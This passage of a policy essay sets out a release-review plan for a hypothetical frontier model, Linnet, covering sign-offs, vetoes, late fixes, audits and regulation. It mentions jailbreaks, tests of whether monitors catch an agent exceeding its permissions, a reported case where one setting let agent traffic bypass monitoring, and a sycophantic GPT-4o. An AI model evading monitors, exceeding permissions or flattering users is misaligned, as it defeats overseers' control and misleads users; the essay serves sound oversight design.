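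The last planned tests end a full week before the CEO's decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, asks companies to state how long their safety teams had to interpret results before deployment, and treats a few hours or days as a sign of haste. The plan's seven working days are a judgment call. A company that finds them too short could start testing on an earlier snapshot.

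### Who signs off on what

The plan divides the work using the three lines of defense, a model common in banking that *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies to AI companies. The teams that build and sell a product manage its risks. Specialists in areas such as law and security help them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, who are independent of management, check whether the arrangement works and report to the board. At Linnet's company, a chief risk officer who doesn't run research or sales leads the specialists.

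| Sign-off | Question | Evidence | Binding or advisory | Deadline | If there is no answer | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Is the release lawful in each launch country? | Draft Model Report, terms of use, public claims | Advisory, with a veto for any country where release would break the law | Day 27 | The general counsel answers by the next day, or drops the country from the launch | General counsel |
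| Security | Are the weights and customers' data safe? | Access records, attempted break-ins, prompt injection tests | Advisory, with a veto if an unauthorized person or program can copy the weights | Day 25 | The head of security answers by the next day; until then the release waits | Head of security |
| Misuse | Could someone use Linnet to cause severe harm despite its safeguards? | Capability tests without refusals, expert red-teaming | Advisory, with a veto if a universal jailbreak works | Day 25 | The chief risk officer answers by the next day; until then the release waits | Chief risk officer |
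| Loss of control | Does Linnet stay within its permissions, and would monitoring catch it if it didn't? | Tests of Linnet as an agent, training records, tests of the monitors | Advisory, with a veto if Linnet fails an alignment test whose pass mark the company set beforehand | Day 25 | The chief risk officer answers by the next day; until then the release waits | Chief risk officer |
| Government testing | Is there a national security risk that the company missed? | Government tests of the same snapshot | Advisory, unless an agency issues a legal order | Day 25 | The release can go ahead, and the CEO records that the findings were missing | CEO |

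The critics Schuett cites complain that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". They also worry that specialists work too closely with profit-seeking colleagues to challenge them. Schuett replies that the three-lines model should be implemented better rather than abandoned, but he found no high-quality studies showing that it reduces risk. Linnet's plan therefore borrows the model's division of labor without assuming that three lines are safer than one. Each reviewer answers a different question, and the CEO alone decides whether to release.

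The rules for reviewers who don't answer in time follow from the comparison of missed deadlines in "Drug approval deadlines and what they did to safety". They differ because the company can handle a missing answer about one country's law by limiting the launch, while a missing answer about biological weapons affects everyone. The most debatable choice is letting the release proceed without the government's findings. The June order allows it, and the company's own experts will have tested for the same dangers, but they can't use classified information.

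### Vetoes and unexpected concerns

Reviewers can veto the release only on the grounds in the table, which the company writes down before anyone knows how Linnet will perform. Limiting the grounds makes it less likely that a good model gets stuck, and writing them down early makes it harder to argue them away just before launch. Only the board's safety committee, not the CEO, can override a veto, and it has to give its reasons in writing.

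This list will miss something. NASA's launch rules set no temperature limit for the shuttle's booster joints, and the engineers who proposed one the night before Challenger's launch were right. Anyone reviewing Linnet, including an outside tester, can therefore raise a new concern by describing what could go wrong, why they think so and what test would help settle it. The launch team has two working days to run the test or explain in writing why it won't.

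If the reviewer is still worried, the chief risk officer can hold the release once, for up to three working days. The CEO then decides, and the board gets the objection at the same time. The CEO could still make the wrong decision, but couldn't later claim not to have heard the objection. The procedure works much like NASA's formal dissent.

### A safety fix on day 24

On day 24, while writing up the results, the misuse reviewer realizes that two minor jailbreaks can be combined into a universal one, which is grounds for a veto. The security and loss-of-control reviewers have already signed off, but engineers now have to train Linnet to refuse more requests. A new snapshot is ready on the morning of day 26.

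Engineers rerun all the automated tests that day. The company has set limits for how far each score can move before a sign-off reopens. Linnet's scores for prompt injection resistance and agent behavior stay within those limits, so the security and loss-of-control sign-offs stand. The findings on Linnet's biology knowledge also stand, because testers measured that knowledge without refusals and the new training is unlikely to have added to it.

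The misuse team attacks the new snapshot from day 26 to day 28, and government testers get it at the same time. The misuse team signs off on day 28, the lawyer updates the Model Report by day 30, and the CEO decides on day 32. Linnet comes out on day 33, three days late. The company might have saved time by adding a filter instead of retraining, since a filter leaves the model unchanged.

Anthropic did something similar with its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practice on. In April 2026 it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems. Fixed environments had to pass certification again before returning to training. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. At Linnet's company, each reviewer therefore decides whether to reopen their own sign-off, and the launch team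 has no say. A reviewer can reopen a sign-off even if every score is within its limits, as long as they explain why.

### A security objection on day 28

Suppose instead that Linnet needs no safety fix, but on day 28 a security engineer finds that a former contractor's account can still copy the weights. This is also grounds for a veto. The security team closes the account that afternoon and spends the next two days checking the account's records, which show that nobody used it.

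Security signs off again at the end of day 30. Nobody else has to, because the model hasn't changed and a contractor's account doesn't affect Linnet's ability to answer questions about viruses. The lawyer corrects a paragraph of the Model Report, the CEO decides on day 31, and the release follows on day 32.

If the engineer's objection were less specific, such as a fear that a popular browser extension could trick Linnet into leaking customers' files, no veto would apply. The chief risk officer could hold the release while the team tested the extension, and the CEO would then decide.

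Many companies would be tempted to make everyone approve again after a late problem. They could ask reviewers to sign again, with the usual eight working days between the end of testing and release, or repeat the whole review.

| Disruption | Linnet's plan | Everyone signs again | Everyone repeats the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Safety fix on day 24 | Day 33 | Day 36 | Day 55 |
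| Security objection on day 28 | Day 32 | Day 38 | Day 60 |
| Both | Day 33 | Day 38 | Day 60 |

When both problems occur, Linnet's plan loses no more time than with the safety fix alone, because the security team can finish its work while the lawyer updates the report. If everyone repeats the review after each problem, the review starts over twice. These figures assume that nobody finds anything new the second time. Further objections would widen the gap between the two approaches, as in the rework calculation in "What theory predicts when approvers are added".

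Repeating the full review gives reviewers another chance to notice something they missed. That is a reasonable argument for a repeat after the safety fix, because training can change a model in ways the automated tests don't measure. The argument is very weak after the security objection, because the same people would run the same tests on an identical model. A company worried about missed flaws would learn more from a few days with a new tester than from a second month with the old ones.

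### Checking the plan without adding a signature

Somebody needs to check whether the company follows its own plan. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a team that reports to the board and is independent of senior management. It would look for weaknesses in how the company manages risk, and could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers. If an engineer thought her manager was ignoring a danger, she could go to the auditors, who could take her concern to the board.

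For a company on a tight schedule, delay is the most serious objection to auditing. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws in its methods that would have added weeks or months. He considers such delays worthwhile for both the company and society. He also warns that executives can gain informal influence over auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

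Linnet's plan avoids most of the delay by keeping auditors out of the release decision. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect audits of the model itself to cause the most friction, because they directly hold up releases. They expect audits of governance, such as who can override whom, to cause little. After each launch, Linnet's auditors check whether reviewers had their full time, whether the right sign-offs reopened and what happened to objections. The drawback is that they may discover a bad decision only after the model is in use.

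Outside evaluators can help make the review more independent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. A senior employee would be accountable for responding to their findings, and unresolved concerns would go to the board. In March 2026, a METR evaluator spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally. The evaluator found that changing one setting relabeled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. An auditor who only read the company's reports could easily have missed this. Outside evaluators can also test snapshots of a model during training, which doesn't have to delay its release.

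### When a shorter review is enough

A company that released a model every two weeks under this plan would have three reviews running at once, and many reviews would be for small updates. It would need a shorter review for models that add little risk.

METR's example framework, based on the EU's Code, allows a reduced assessment when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The company must have found no new ways the model could cause severe harm, and the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant capability tests. There must also be no other known change, such as to its safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. The older model generally needs to have been through a full assessment, so that a company can't keep comparing each update with the last one while small increases in risk add up.

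Linnet's company could review such updates in five days, with automated tests and one misuse expert. Five days is a guess, and the company should adjust it after seeing what the shorter reviews miss.

Launch teams may describe important changes as minor, as Meta's could by filling in a questionnaire misleadingly. The chief risk officer therefore decides which review a model gets, and the auditors later examine a random sample of the short reviews. The conditions for a short review concern catastrophic risks. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o might well have met them, since a model can become more flattering without becoming more dangerous in that sense. The short review therefore also needs someone to assess the model's everyday behavior, and the previous version should be ready to restore.

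### What a regulator should require

A regulator could require the parts of this plan that are easy to check and let the company decide the rest. Buhl and colleagues compare specific rules with safety cases as ways to regulate AI. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but can quickly go out of date. Safety cases let developers use whatever methods suit a new model, but regulators need time and expertise to judge them.

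| The regulator requires | The company chooses |
|---|---|
| A named person who makes the release decision | Which executive it is |
| Written grounds for vetoes, deadlines and rules on silence | The number of days for each reviewer |
| Independent testing of the most capable models | The testers, from a list of qualified ones, and the methods |
| Confirmed isolation before cybersecurity tests | How to build and check the test environment |
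| A safety case and a record of unresolved objections | The structure of the argument |
| Prompt reports of serious incidents | How to investigate and fix them |

Some of this is already in place. The EU's Code covers the decision to proceed and responsibility for risk, although small companies can submit a less detailed Model Report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The European Commission's enforcement powers, including recalling models, began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. In Illinois, Senate Bill 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the bill. None of these measures specifies which approvals a company should reopen after a late fix, and they probably shouldn't, because that depends on what the fix changed.

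If a government also wants the power to block releases, it should follow the same rules as the company's reviewers. Its grounds for refusal should be public, except for details that would help an attacker, and it should have 30 days to decide, with one fixed extension for a major change to the model. If the deadline passes without an answer, the company could release the model to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, the group Sexton wants to have first access anyway. A named official would then have ten days to approve a public release or refuse it with reasons. Models whose weights anyone can download should wait for an answer, because a company can't take those weights back.
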